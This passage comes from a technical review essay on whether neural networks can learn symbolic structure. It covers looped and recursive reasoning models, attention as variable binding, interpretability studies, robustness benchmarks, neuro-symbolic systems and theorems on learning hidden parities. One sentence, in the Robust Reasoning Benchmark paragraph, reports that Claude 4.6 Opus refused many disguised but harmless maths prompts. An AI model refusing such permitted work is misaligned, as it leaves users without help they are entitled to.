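| TRM | 5–7 | 87.4 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |

The networks learn the rules of Sudoku from examples alone, which is impressive for their size, but an ordinary solver program given the rules gets every puzzle right.

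The choice of gradient had a large effect. With the one-step gradient, TRM's Sudoku accuracy fell from 87.4% to 56.5%. Running a proper fixed-point solver, which would justify the one-step gradient, was slower and gave worse results. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) varied only the path of the gradient on a task that asks for the missing operators in an arithmetic expression. One setting reached 99.6% accuracy when the expression's result was within the training range and 17.9% when it was larger. Another setting, which sent the gradient through the same number of updates but in different places, reached 71.2% on the larger results. Each setting was run only once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 53 points.

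Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM can fail on a Sudoku with a single empty cell. They attribute this to its loop having no reliable fixed point. The consequence operator cannot fail in this way, because it maps a completed set of conclusions to itself.

### What the recursion contributes

These models combine several kinds of repetition. In ablations, the hierarchy of fast and slow modules contributes least to performance. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, reports in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* that HRM scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. An ordinary transformer of the same size, trained with the same procedure, came within about five points of HRM. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that a looped transformer with one state slightly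 outperformed HRM on Sudoku.

The rounds of refinement matter more. In ARC Prize's experiments, going from one round to two raised the score by 13 points, and eight rounds doubled it. Much of that gain came from training with more rounds, which on this benchmark produces a better network that then needs few steps to answer. A model trained with up to 16 rounds but limited to one when answering scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with only one. ARC Prize also found that HRM receives a label for each puzzle and works only on labels it has trained on. It stores each puzzle's rule in its weights by training on the examples, and cannot take in a new rule after training.

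On Sudoku and mazes, recursion itself seems to produce the improvement. In the experiments of Shakhvalieva and colleagues, a network without recursion solved 18.3% of the Sudokus and 8.0% of the mazes. Their best recursive model, with 13.6 million weights, solved 98.4% and 84.7%. On ARC-AGI-1 the gap was smaller, with 33.5% solved without recursion and 59.5% with it.

Early results also suggested that one state was not enough, because TRM's accuracy fell to 71.9% without the separate scratch state. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) reversed that finding with a single state in which each number is a running average of the network's outputs. The fastest-changing numbers hold only the latest output, while the slowest replace 1/49 of their value per call, so an output keeps 54% of its original weight in them thirty calls later. Only the slower half of the state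 determines the answer.

Without the averaging, the network solved 99.3% of its training puzzles but only 55.0% of new ones. Averaging raised accuracy on new puzzles to 91.2%. TRM, trained on the same data with the same amount of computation, peaked at 88.3% and then fell to 77.3% as training continued. Running the new model for 64 rounds at test time instead of 16 raised its accuracy to 96.7%. It has one state, one update rule and one loop, which makes it closer than HRM is to the limited recursion that Bader and Hitzler counted among the standard principles.

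### Loops in language models

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a looped language model with 3.5 billion weights. It has eight distinct layers and repeats the middle four about 32 times, for an effective depth of 132. The model starts from a random state and receives the input again at every pass. During training, the number of passes varies, and the gradient runs through only the last eight. More passes at test time improved its performance on reasoning benchmarks, up to the computation that a model with 50 billion weights would need.

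Such comparisons can make looping look better than it is, because 32 passes also take about 32 times as much computation in training. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, argue that the fair comparison for this model is an ordinary one with 112 billion weights. Their own model, Loopie, which has 20 billion weights and applies each layer twice, outperformed an ordinary model with 30 billion weights that took about as long to train. They estimate that Loopie does 42% more arithmetic per token, but it needs less memory, which allowed larger batches and made up the time. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports a less favourable result. At equal computation per answer, a looped model came close to an ordinary one with 3.9 billion weights while using 37% as many, but it took 1.4 times as much computation to train.

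### Reasoning text as a loop

Language models that write out their reasoning before answering, a practice known as chain of thought, already run in a loop. The model produces one token, adds it to the text and processes the whole text again. For the chain of fifty rules, it can write a₁, then a₂, and so on. Each line needs only one lookup, so a fixed number of layers is enough. The text serves as an external memory that the model extends but never erases, so later steps can use every earlier conclusion.

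In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out how much writing intermediate steps adds to what a transformer of fixed depth can compute. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can recognise every regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with finitely many states can check. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, including inference from propositional rules. Like the earlier existence proofs, these theorems cover only what transformers can express.

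Because the tokens are discrete, choosing one rounds the state to a clean symbol, much like the clean-up step in Plate's method, so small numerical errors do not build up from step to step. However, one token from a vocabulary of 65,536 carries only 16 bits, while the looped state of Geiping and colleagues' model holds 5,280 numbers per token. A wrong token also stays in the text. If each of fifty steps is right 99% of the time and the model never corrects itself, the whole chain is right about 61% of the time.

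Choosing a token is not differentiable, so the gradient cannot pass through the loop, but training does not need it to. When people supply worked solutions, every token has its own target and the network receives the correct earlier tokens as input, so training only has to teach a single step, as with FineBlend. When only final answers are available, reinforcement learning can generate many attempts and make the successful ones more likely.

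Wang and colleagues call reasoning text "a crutch, not a satisfactory solution", because it is slow and one bad step can derail it. All the early 2025 language models they tested scored 0% on the extreme Sudokus and hard mazes. But on the first version of ARC-AGI, Grok 4, a large model that reasons in text, scored 66.7%, according to the leaderboard figures that Jolicoeur-Martineau cites, well above HRM and TRM.

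A loop that writes no text can also be trained on step-by-step targets. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, gave a looped transformer a set of blank positions and trained the state at each one to predict the corresponding token of a worked solution. The loop refines all the positions in parallel. At 3 billion weights, it matched a model that writes out its reasoning, and its reasoning phase was 2.5 to 6.9 times faster. Earlier methods of this kind had fallen behind written reasoning above 1 billion weights.

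## What transformers keep and break, and what they learn

Almost all current language models, including those that write out their reasoning, are transformers. The transformer is a good test of Bader and Hitzler's claim because it trains extremely well and has to handle names, roles and rules in almost everything people write. They also listed their four principles twelve years before the transformer was published, so they could not have fitted the list to it.

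A transformer represents each token as a vector and updates the vectors layer by layer. Each layer consists of attention, which moves information between tokens, and a small feedforward network, which processes each token's vector separately.

### Attention and the four principles

At each position, attention multiplies the token's vector by three matrices of trained weights. This gives a query, which encodes what information the position needs, a key, which other positions use to find this one, and a value, which holds the information they receive. If the matrices Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, the formula that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017 is

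Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the number of entries in a key. For a single token, this is much the same soft lookup that the Neural Turing Machine uses to read its memory. The query's dot products with the keys, divided by √d, go through a softmax, and the output is the average of the values with the resulting weights.

In a language model, each token can use only itself and earlier tokens. Each copy of the operation has its own three matrices and is called a head. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

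Attention keeps the first principle, since all its signals are real numbers and every step is differentiable. It also keeps recursion limited, because a single pass contains no loops and the only loop simply feeds each new token back in as input.

Normalisation layers keep most signals within a similar range, and dividing by √d does the same for the attention scores. If the d entries of each query and key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With d = 64, scores typically differ by 8 or more. A token that leads the only other token by 8 gets a weight of 0.9997, and the slope of that weight with respect to the token's score is only 0.0003. Dividing by √d reduces the lead to 1, which gives a weight of 0.73 and a slope of 0.197.

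Attention breaks the principle of simple units. A standard unit multiplies each incoming signal by a stored weight, but in attention, signals multiply other signals. Queries and keys produce the attention weights, which then multiply the values, and all three depend on the input. The network therefore recomputes the strength of the connection between two positions for every new text. As with Smolensky's binding units and Llama's SwiGLU gates, the products have simple derivatives, and the transformer still learns.

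An attention head uses the same three matrices at every position, so what it learns from one position applies to all of them. Marcus's result about copying therefore does not cover this design.

### A lookup with three tokens

Suppose the first token encodes "a is 3", the second encodes "b is 7", and the third is used to look up the value of a. Its query is (2, 2, 0, 0), which is also the key for the name a. With d = 4, the scores are dot products divided by 2.

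| Token | Key | Value | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a is 3 | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 3 | 4 | 0.965 |
| b is 7 | (0, 0, 2, 2) | 7 | 0 | 0.018 |
| a? | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.018 |

The output is 0.965 × 3 + 0.018 × 7, or about 3.02. If the text instead gives a the value 7 and b the value 3, the same matrices return 6.81, which is still closest to 7. The binding of a to its value exists only in the signals, not in any weight, so the network doesn't need a separate unit for each pair of name and value.

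The example leaves out two complications. In a real program, "a", "=" and "3" are separate tokens, so an earlier layer has to copy the name to the position of its value. And if the program sets a to 3 and later to 7, both keys match and the head returns 4.95, so the network also needs information about order.

Without the softmax, an attention head would be one of Smolensky's tensor product memories, with keys as roles and values as fillers. Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber drew this connection in 2021. The softmax suppresses values whose keys do not match the query, so they add less noise to the answer.

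A lookup like this also gets a training signal before it works. When the network's parameters are random, the three tokens have attention weights near 1/3, where the slope of the softmax is about 0.22. SHRUTI's pulses and FineBlend's winner-take-all units had no such slope.

### Looking up variables in small programs

The hand-made lookup shows only that attention can express binding. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) tests whether transformers learn to do this through training. They trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million weights on 450,000 short programs. Each program has 16 assignments, such as k=2, j=k and w=j, and ends with a query for the value of one variable. The answer can be up to four assignments away, and other chains of assignments act as distractors. The trained network answered over 99.9% of 49,000 new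 programs correctly.

Accuracy rose in stages. The network first learned only that the answer is a digit, which gave 12% accuracy. It then learned to return the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This shortcut raised accuracy to 56% because the program generator tended to start long chains early. The network learned to follow the chain only after a long plateau, and accuracy then rose to 99%.

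To see how the trained network worked, Wu and colleagues ran it on pairs of programs that differed in one respect, copied part of the internal state from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. It did 92.17% of the time when they copied the 10 directions that seemed to encode the digit, and 87.08% of the time when they copied the 26 that seemed to encode the variable's name. Attention heads in successive layers followed successive steps of the chain, and one head handled both the second and third steps.

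The finished network also kept the shortcut. It still mostly fetched the answer directly when the answer was on the first line, and used the chain-following mechanism in the other cases. A conventional interpreter would process all these programs the same way. The test programs came from the same generator as the training programs, with the same 26 names and at most four steps, so the experiment does not show whether the network could follow a chain of ten steps.

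### Binding in language models

Language models learn from ordinary text, where nobody labels the bindings. Feng and Steinhardt (*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, 2023) proposed that a model marks an entity and its attribute with the same abstract identifier. In "Alice is friendly, Bob is tall", Alice and "friendly" would share one identifier, and Bob and "tall" another. They found such identifiers in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families, and could transplant them from one task to another. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, 2024) found that part of the identifier encodes the order in which the text mentions things, and that changing this part affects the binding.

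Order turns out to be an unreliable guide in longer texts. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a model could find Ann in three ways:

- **By position:** "pie" is in the second clause, so return the name in the second clause.
- **By content:** return the name that goes with "pie".
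- **By pointer:** use a direct reference to Ann that an earlier layer has already set up.

*Mixing Mechanisms* uses pairs of texts designed so that, after the model's internal state is copied from one text to the other, each method would lead to a different answer. With 20 clauses, position controlled the answer near the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle, where the position signal was blurred and the model often chose a neighbouring clause. The other two methods partly made up for this. A formula that mixed all three matched the models' next-word probabilities with 95% agreement. These results support the idea that language models bind, but by several overlapping methods whose reliability depends on where in the list a fact stands. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) reports the same weakness in the middle of a list of ten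 for Gemma-2-2B-Instruct.

Less is known about bindings that change. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) identifies a mechanism that updates the contents of boxes after one swap, but its experiments did not cover several swaps in a row. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that changing CodeLlama-13B's internal marker for an object's presence had the intended effect on that object but often disturbed the others.

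### Rules over arbitrary words

A recent experiment closely resembles Marcus's sentence experiment, in which a network trained on "a rose is a rose" failed to complete "a blicket is a". Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Meta's open-weight model Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern and an unfinished third. The pattern was either ABA, as in "cup pen cup", or ABB, as in "cup pen pen". The words were random, so the model could not rely on familiar associations between them. It completed 95% of the sequences correctly.

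Yang and colleagues traced this ability to three groups of attention heads:

1. Heads in early layers compare the words within an example and mark the last one as an A or a B.
2. Heads in middle layers use the marks from the earlier examples to predict which one comes next.
3. Heads in late layers look up the word that has this mark in the unfinished example.

To separate the mark from the word, they used pairs of prompts in which the same word was an A in one and a B in the other. Copying the output of the relevant heads between the prompts pushed the model towards the other rule's answer. When they switched off heads one by one, starting with the most important, the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. Starting with unimportant heads, they had to switch off almost all the heads in the model to get the same result.

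These causal tests used only 20 prompts for each purpose, all of which the model had answered correctly. The first two groups of heads also kept some information about the particular word, so the marks were not purely abstract. The tests used random words rather than new ones. Training had already given each random word a useful vector, whereas no training example had switched on the unit for Marcus's "blicket".

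Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked whether attention was responsible. They trained networks from scratch on the same two patterns. They then replaced the average internal signal for one rule with that for the other, and measured how often the answer switched to match. This "flip rate" measures how far the network relies on an abstract representation of the rule. The results depended strongly on the variety of the training data:

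| Training data for the transformer | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 2 rules, 50 different words | 0% |
| 2 rules, 100 words | 5% |
| 10 rules, 100 words | 95% |
| 2 rules, 500 words or more | close to 100% |

The flip rate also fell from 98% to almost zero when each word appeared in only one role in training, either A or B. Some networks with small vocabularies developed the abstract mechanism, but only long after they had learned to give correct answers.

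The kind of network mattered much less. Li and Webb trained a plain feedforward network with no attention, and it reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs. Its only disadvantage was that it took about 40,000 training steps to reach top accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. On a second task, matching entities with attributes, both kinds of network also reached 100%.

This fits poorly with the premise that standard units make structure hard to learn, because the feedforward network follows the principles more closely than a transformer does. However, the feedforward network differs slightly from the type Marcus tested, because it uses the same vector for a word wherever the word appears. It also reads a fixed number of positions, and every two-rule problem had five words. Attention can apply the same lookup to a text of any length, but a network with separate weights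 for each position cannot.

### Roles and fillers inside the vectors

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for tensor products in networks that nobody had designed to contain them. They first guess the roles, for example that each letter's role is its distance from both ends of the list. They then fit a tensor product formula to the network's internal vectors, replace those vectors with the formula's, and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

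They first tried this on small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. Across feedforward networks, recurrent networks and transformers, the substitution preserved the whole answer at least 97% of the time on average. A formula that ignored the order of the letters failed.

For a larger test, they used GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three kinds of sentence transformation. They replaced the model's vectors for the problem in every layer, and accuracy fell by no more than 2.4 percentage points on any task. The best formulas used roles specific to the task, such as "second letter of the list called x". They chose these roles by hand, so a different set might fit equally well.

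The formula also let them edit single parts of a problem. Given −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the vector for "3 in this position" and added the one for "8 in this position". The model's answer changed from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. They could also move "polite" from the tourists to the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists". Over 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

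### When the surface changes

A program that follows a rule gives the same result whatever the names are. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether language models do the same, using GSM-Symbolic, a set of 100 templates for school mathematics problems in which the names and numbers can vary. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) recounts that adding an irrelevant sentence cut accuracy by up to 65%. Also in 2024, Chen and colleagues found that accuracy fell by over 30% when they changed only the order of the premises.

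Newer models do much better on some of these tests. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (August 2026) describes changing the problems behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways, each at several strengths. The stronger models largely handled changes of format and wording. They did worst on questions with impossible premises, where the right response is that there is no answer.

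Handing the exact steps to a conventional program did not remove the sensitivity to names and numbers. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (May 2026) compares ways of solving GSM-Symbolic problems, and the least robust was having the model write a program for an interpreter to run. A likely reason is that models now do school arithmetic reliably without help, so the interpreter corrects errors they rarely make.

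*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, April 2026) made more drastic surface changes. It disguised problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, in 13 ways that left the mathematics unchanged, such as reversing the order of the words, writing the text in a zigzag across a grid, or alternating the words of two problems. Each prompt explained how to undo the change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely kept their accuracy. Claude 4.6 Opus did not, but it refused many of the disguised prompts, so its result is weak evidence about its reasoning. Among models with public weights, the average drop in accuracy was as high as 54%, and some disguises reduced accuracy by 100%.

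Length caused a separate problem. When Golikov and colleagues asked for several unrelated problems in one answer and marked only the last, all the open-weight models they tested, with 7 to 120 billion weights, did worse than on a single problem. The closed models declined less. The researchers attribute the decline to the model's earlier reasoning, which stays in the text and still receives some of the attention weight. This is the same leak as in the three-token lookup, where the wrong value still contributed 0.018 of its size, but spread over thousands of tokens.

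The large drops of 2024 therefore no longer describe the best models, but they still describe many open-weight models on unfamiliar formats. The 2026 tests do not rule out errors that a rule-following program would not make.

### How exact is the structure?

McCoy and colleagues take a middle position in the old dispute between Fodor and Pylyshyn and the connectionists, arguing that trained networks approach symbol systems but never quite become them. Their best evidence comes from the vector that a language model computes for the full stop at the end of a sentence. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from this vector. It reconstructed 71% of complex sentences exactly from GPT-OSS-20b's own vectors and 96% from tensor product approximations of them, although it had trained only on the real vectors. The simplest explanation is that the real vectors are a noisy version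 of a cleaner structure.

Yang and colleagues suggest that this approximate structure, which retains some information about particular words, may also explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, doubt that classical logic is the right standard. They had models learn the meaning of invented words such as "wudsy" from labelled examples, where the rule might be "blue or small, but not both" or "the same shape as a yellow object". The models matched people's answers at least as well as the best symbolic model, a Bayesian program with built-in logical operators. But the models' predictions about which rules people infer were qualitatively different from the program's, so the models were probably not implementing the same program internally.

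It may seem odd that networks with such orderly vectors still generalise poorly to new combinations. In a 2020 study by Kim and Linzen, networks that had met "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may build the orderly structure only for combinations that occur in the data. Their own formula did extend to unseen pairs of word and role, but they had withheld those pairs only from the formula, and the network had trained on them. They also note that the structure may depend on training data that symbolic systems produced, a possibility they credit to Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*

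### A theory of how training could produce symbols

*Why Neural Network Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-based Training* (Wang and Wang, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation for why gradient descent might lead to symbol-like solutions. Its main example is a network that learns an operation such as addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network has one hidden layer, whose units square their summed inputs. After a change of coordinates, the loss depends on the weights only through certain products of three weights, averaged over the hidden units. The loss reaches its minimum when some of these averages equal 1 and the rest equal 0, much like a list of true and false statements.

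Under their assumptions, each average ρ follows its own gradient, undisturbed by the others. If its target is 1 and C is a positive constant, then

dρ/dt = C(1 − ρ), and so ρ = 1 − e^(−Ct)

when ρ starts at 0. It reaches 0.95 at t = 3/C and keeps approaching 1, so a smooth process ends in a nearly discrete state.

The theorem treats the hidden layer as infinitely wide and makes three further assumptions:

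- The weights start as independent random numbers from a normal distribution.
- Every product that matters has an odd number of factors, at least three.
- Training treats all directions in weight space alike, so rotating or reflecting the weights rotates or reflects each update in the same way.

Wang and Wang call their theory idealised and acknowledge that the third assumption does not hold by default, though they say a suitable design can enforce it. Taken literally, the assumptions also conflict and rule out the process that the theorem describes. The third assumption covers reflections, including flipping the sign of every weight. The random starting weights are equally likely to have either sign, and training that respects the flip keeps them balanced. But a product of three weights changes sign under the flip, so its average would stay at 0 and never climb to 1. Training may still be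 able to push averages towards 0 or 1, but the proof does not establish this for real networks, and it does not cover attention or variable binding.

### Building the structure in

If training produces only approximate structure, designers could try to supply exact structure. *Neuro-symbolic Models in AI* (Lappin, 2025) reviews such attempts and finds little benefit. It distinguishes models that inject symbols into a network from "federative" models, in which a network and a separate reasoning program perform different tasks.

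Most of his evidence on injection concerns grammar. Before transformers, several groups built LSTMs that followed a sentence's syntax tree, which slightly improved results on tasks such as judging sentiment. In 2021 Bai and colleagues built syntax trees into the attention of BERT and RoBERTa, two transformers for language tasks, and accuracy on a standard collection of tests mostly rose by 1% to 2%. Sachan and colleagues added grammatical links to the same models that year and also gained 1% to 2%. On one task, working out who did what to whom, they gained 2% to 5% when they tested the models on unfamiliar kinds of text.

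Lappin adds that the gains tend to shrink as the plain network gets more training data. In the 1990s, KBANN's large lead on small sets of DNA examples likewise faded as the sets grew. Lappin suggests that networks may be unable to absorb symbols easily because they represent regularities so differently. Another possible explanation, based on the findings of McCoy and colleagues, is that a network that already encodes which word fills which role may gain little from being given that information again.

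Lappin's own examples are more mixed than his conclusion suggests. Abdullah and colleagues added hand-made features to a network that outlines aneurysms in brain images, and its overlap with the correct outline rose from 0.916 to 0.968, which removed more than 60% of the remaining error. Lu and colleagues built logical operators into a network for diagnosing diabetes, and it scored 0.688 on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 0.638 for the best traditional method. As Lappin points out, they never compared it with the same network without the logic, so the source of the gain is unclear.

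Lappin finds the federative models, which keep the neural and symbolic parts separate, more promising. In one, by Cunnington and colleagues, a neural network labels the contents of an image and a logic program learns rules from the labels. It needed far less training data than purely neural systems and handled rotated images better. In another, a language model translates an optimisation problem into a form that a conventional solver can handle. This helped GPT-4o considerably, but Llama 3.1 70B did not do well with the same solver. Lappin calls the advantage of keeping the two parts separate "still a conjecture" and asks for comparisons that use current transformers on both sides.

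## Whether the trade-off is necessary

Lappin's call for fairer comparisons also applies to Bader and Hitzler's claim. A system could do poorly because of its data or training procedure, not because learning and structure necessarily conflict. A proof that gradient training must fail would be stronger evidence. Such a proof exists for one family of functions, hidden parities.

### Hidden parities

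In one learning task, the input is d bits, and the target output depends on a hidden subset of them. The target is 1 if an even number of the bits in the subset are on and −1 if an odd number are. The task is to learn from examples which of the 2^d possible subsets is the hidden one.

A small standard network can express every one of these functions. If the subset has k bits and s of them are on, the formula

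1 − 2s + 4·max(0, s − 1) − 4·max(0, s − 2) + …

with terms up to s − (k − 1), gives 1 for even s and −1 for odd s. For s = 3 it gives 1 − 6 + 8 − 4 = −1. One hidden layer of k ReLUs is enough.

Training fails because a nearly correct set of bits gives no better accuracy than a wrong one. The parity of bits 1, 2 and 3 equals the parity of bits 1 and 2 when bit 3 is off and is the opposite when bit 3 is on, so the two functions agree on exactly half of all inputs. The same is true of any two different parities. A network that computes the parity of 29 of the 30 hidden bits is therefore right on only half of all inputs.

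The gradient has the same defect. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for one weight is the average of (p − h) · g, where p is the network's output, h is the target and g is the rate at which p changes with the weight. Only the average of h · g depends on the hidden subset. The 2^d parities are uncorrelated with one another, so the squares of their correlations with g add up to the mean square of g. If that mean square is 1, the average squared correlation is 1/2^d. For 30 bits, the typical correlation is 1/32,768, and reducing the sampling noise to that size takes about a billion random examples. For 50 bits, the typical correlation is about one in 33 million, which is below the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic.

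Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved a bound of this kind for the whole gradient of any differentiable network. They also trained networks with one hidden layer of 10d ReLUs, wide enough to express every parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than chance in a reasonable time. Gaussian elimination, which does not use gradients, solves the task easily. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2, and for 30 bits about 32 random examples are enough, on average, to find the subset.

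The bound applies to both standard and non-standard networks, so it gives little support to a trade-off between them. A single product unit, as proposed by Durbin and Rumelhart, can express any parity, but its gradient contains just as little information about which bits matter. The bound also depends on the relevant subset of bits being unknown. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable LSTM can learn the parity of all the bits, where the subset is fixed in advance.

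### A network that imitates any efficient learner

A second theorem seems to contradict the first. Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that gradient training can match any efficient learning algorithm, meaning one whose running time and number of examples grow only polynomially with the size of the input. For each such algorithm, there is a polynomial-size network with specially constructed starting weights that reaches almost the same accuracy when gradient descent trains it on one example at a time. The starting weights do not depend on the function being learned.

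The construction turns the network into a small computer. All units share one activation function, which equals x³ between −1 and 1, 2 above 1.5, and −2 below −1.5.

- **Fixed logic.** The number 2 stands for true and −2 for false. An "and" unit adds its two inputs and subtracts 2, so its total is 2 if both are true and −2 or −6 otherwise. These totals all lie on the flat parts, where the slope is zero, so backpropagation never changes the unit's weights.
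- **Memory.** The sign of one weight stores one bit. The logic units can block every path from that weight to the output, which keeps the gradient at zero, or open one. If a path is open and the network gives a wrong answer, a single training step multiplies the weight by exactly −1.
- **Guessing.** A correct answer produces no gradient, so the memory can change only after a wrong one. The network therefore guesses the label at random, prepares to store the example with that label, and outputs the opposite. If the guess was right, the output is wrong and the training step stores the example. If the guess was wrong, nothing changes, so about half of the examples go to waste.

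To learn a hidden parity of 30 bits, such a network needs 930 bits of memory to store 30 labelled examples, plus a small counter. After seeing about 60 examples, it can work out the answer for any new input by combining the stored ones.

This network follows all four of Bader and Hitzler's principles. It sends real numbers through simple, identical units with outputs between −2 and 2, and it has no loops. Here, the saturation that stalls ordinary training keeps the logic from being overwritten.

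The two theorems are compatible because they assume different ways of computing the gradient. Abbe and Sandon also proved that no network of polynomial size learns hidden parities, whatever its starting weights, if each step uses the gradient averaged over all inputs plus a tiny amount of random noise. When the number of input bits n is large, even 2^(n/10) steps are too few. A single example gives an exact equation about the hidden subset, but averaging over all inputs loses the individual equations.

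Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, found that what networks can learn by gradient descent depends on how finely the computer rounds the gradient compared with the batch size, the number of examples averaged in each step. If every entry of the gradient lies between −1 and 1 and the computer rounds it to a multiple of 1/1,024, suitable networks can imitate any learner with batches of fewer than 128 examples. With batches much larger than a million times log n, they can learn only what is learnable from approximate averages over the data, which excludes hidden parities. What they can learn with batch sizes in between is unsettled.

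Abbe and Sandon's theorem shows that a standard architecture can both hold exact logic and learn by backpropagation, so the trade-off is not absolute. But the theorem does not describe how real networks learn, because the designer writes the learning algorithm into the starting weights and each gradient step only stores data for it. Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to replace a learning algorithm with such a network. Ordinary training starts from random weights, which treat all inputs alike, and from that start noisy full-gradient training cannot learn a typical hidden parity.

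### Compiled programs and trained networks

A compiler that turns programs into network weights allows a controlled comparison, because the compiled network can have the same architecture as a trained one. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents such a compiler for transformers that reuse the same weights in every layer. An ALTA program lists its variables, the lookups that attention should perform, and the rules for the feedforward part.

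One of their programs computes the parity of a sequence from left to right. Each position holds its bit and a "done" flag, which starts out set only at the first position. In every layer, a position whose left neighbour is done replaces its bit with the exclusive or of its bit and its neighbour's, then sets its flag. For the sequence 1, 0, 1, the second position becomes 1 after one layer and the third becomes 0 after two, so the number of ones is even. Another program counts the ones in a single attention step and then checks whether the total is even.

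The compiled networks made no mistakes. Shaw and colleagues then trained several kinds of transformer on examples of up to 20 bits and tested them on 21 to 40 bits. The trained networks handled some longer sequences, but failed when the number of ones was higher than any in training. The counting program behaves the same way if it has rules only for the totals that occurred in training. Training therefore favoured the counting program, which has fewer layers, even though it needs 31 rules and the left-to-right program needs 7.

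More detailed training data helped in one case. Shaw and colleagues recorded the value of every variable at every layer while a program ran. They compiled the attention weights in advance and trained the feedforward weights to reproduce the recorded values. With the left-to-right program, the network worked at all tested lengths if it encoded positions relative to one another, but with absolute positions it failed on longer sequences, because training had never set the weights for positions beyond the twentieth.

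The gap between compiled and trained transformers was larger on SCAN, a set of tasks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The compiled program parses the command into a tree and reads off the actions. It got every example right with fewer than 2,000 hidden units in its feedforward part, though it needed up to 512 layers. Transformers trained on the same task, with up to 256 encoder layers and 256 decoder layers, all did poorly on the difficult test sets, and adding layers did not help.

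One possible explanation is that the usual loss doesn't favor the general program over a narrower solution that fits the training data equally well. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, tested this with a loss that also counts the bits needed to describe the weights, so simple, regular weights have a lower loss. They applied it to parity, starting from either random or compiled weights.

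| Starting weights | Loss | Bits to describe the weights | Accuracy, training data | Accuracy, longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Standard | – | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | With description length | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled | With description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The compiled weights have a description over 3,000 times shorter, so the new loss is much lower for them, but training from a random start never got near them. The failure was therefore in the search, since both the architecture and the loss allowed the right solution. Shaw and colleagues saw the same problem when a small two-layer network had to copy its input, a task similar to Marcus's. These are small experiments by one team, and nobody knows how far the results carry over to large language models. But they hold the architecture fixed, unlike the older comparisons of neural-symbolic systems.

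Other work shows that the search can succeed with a suitable design. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reports that a standard transformer recovered an exclusive-or pattern left out of its training data, while methods based on interpolation never did. The paper also reports that transformers fail on longer sequences, which it attributes to how they encode positions.

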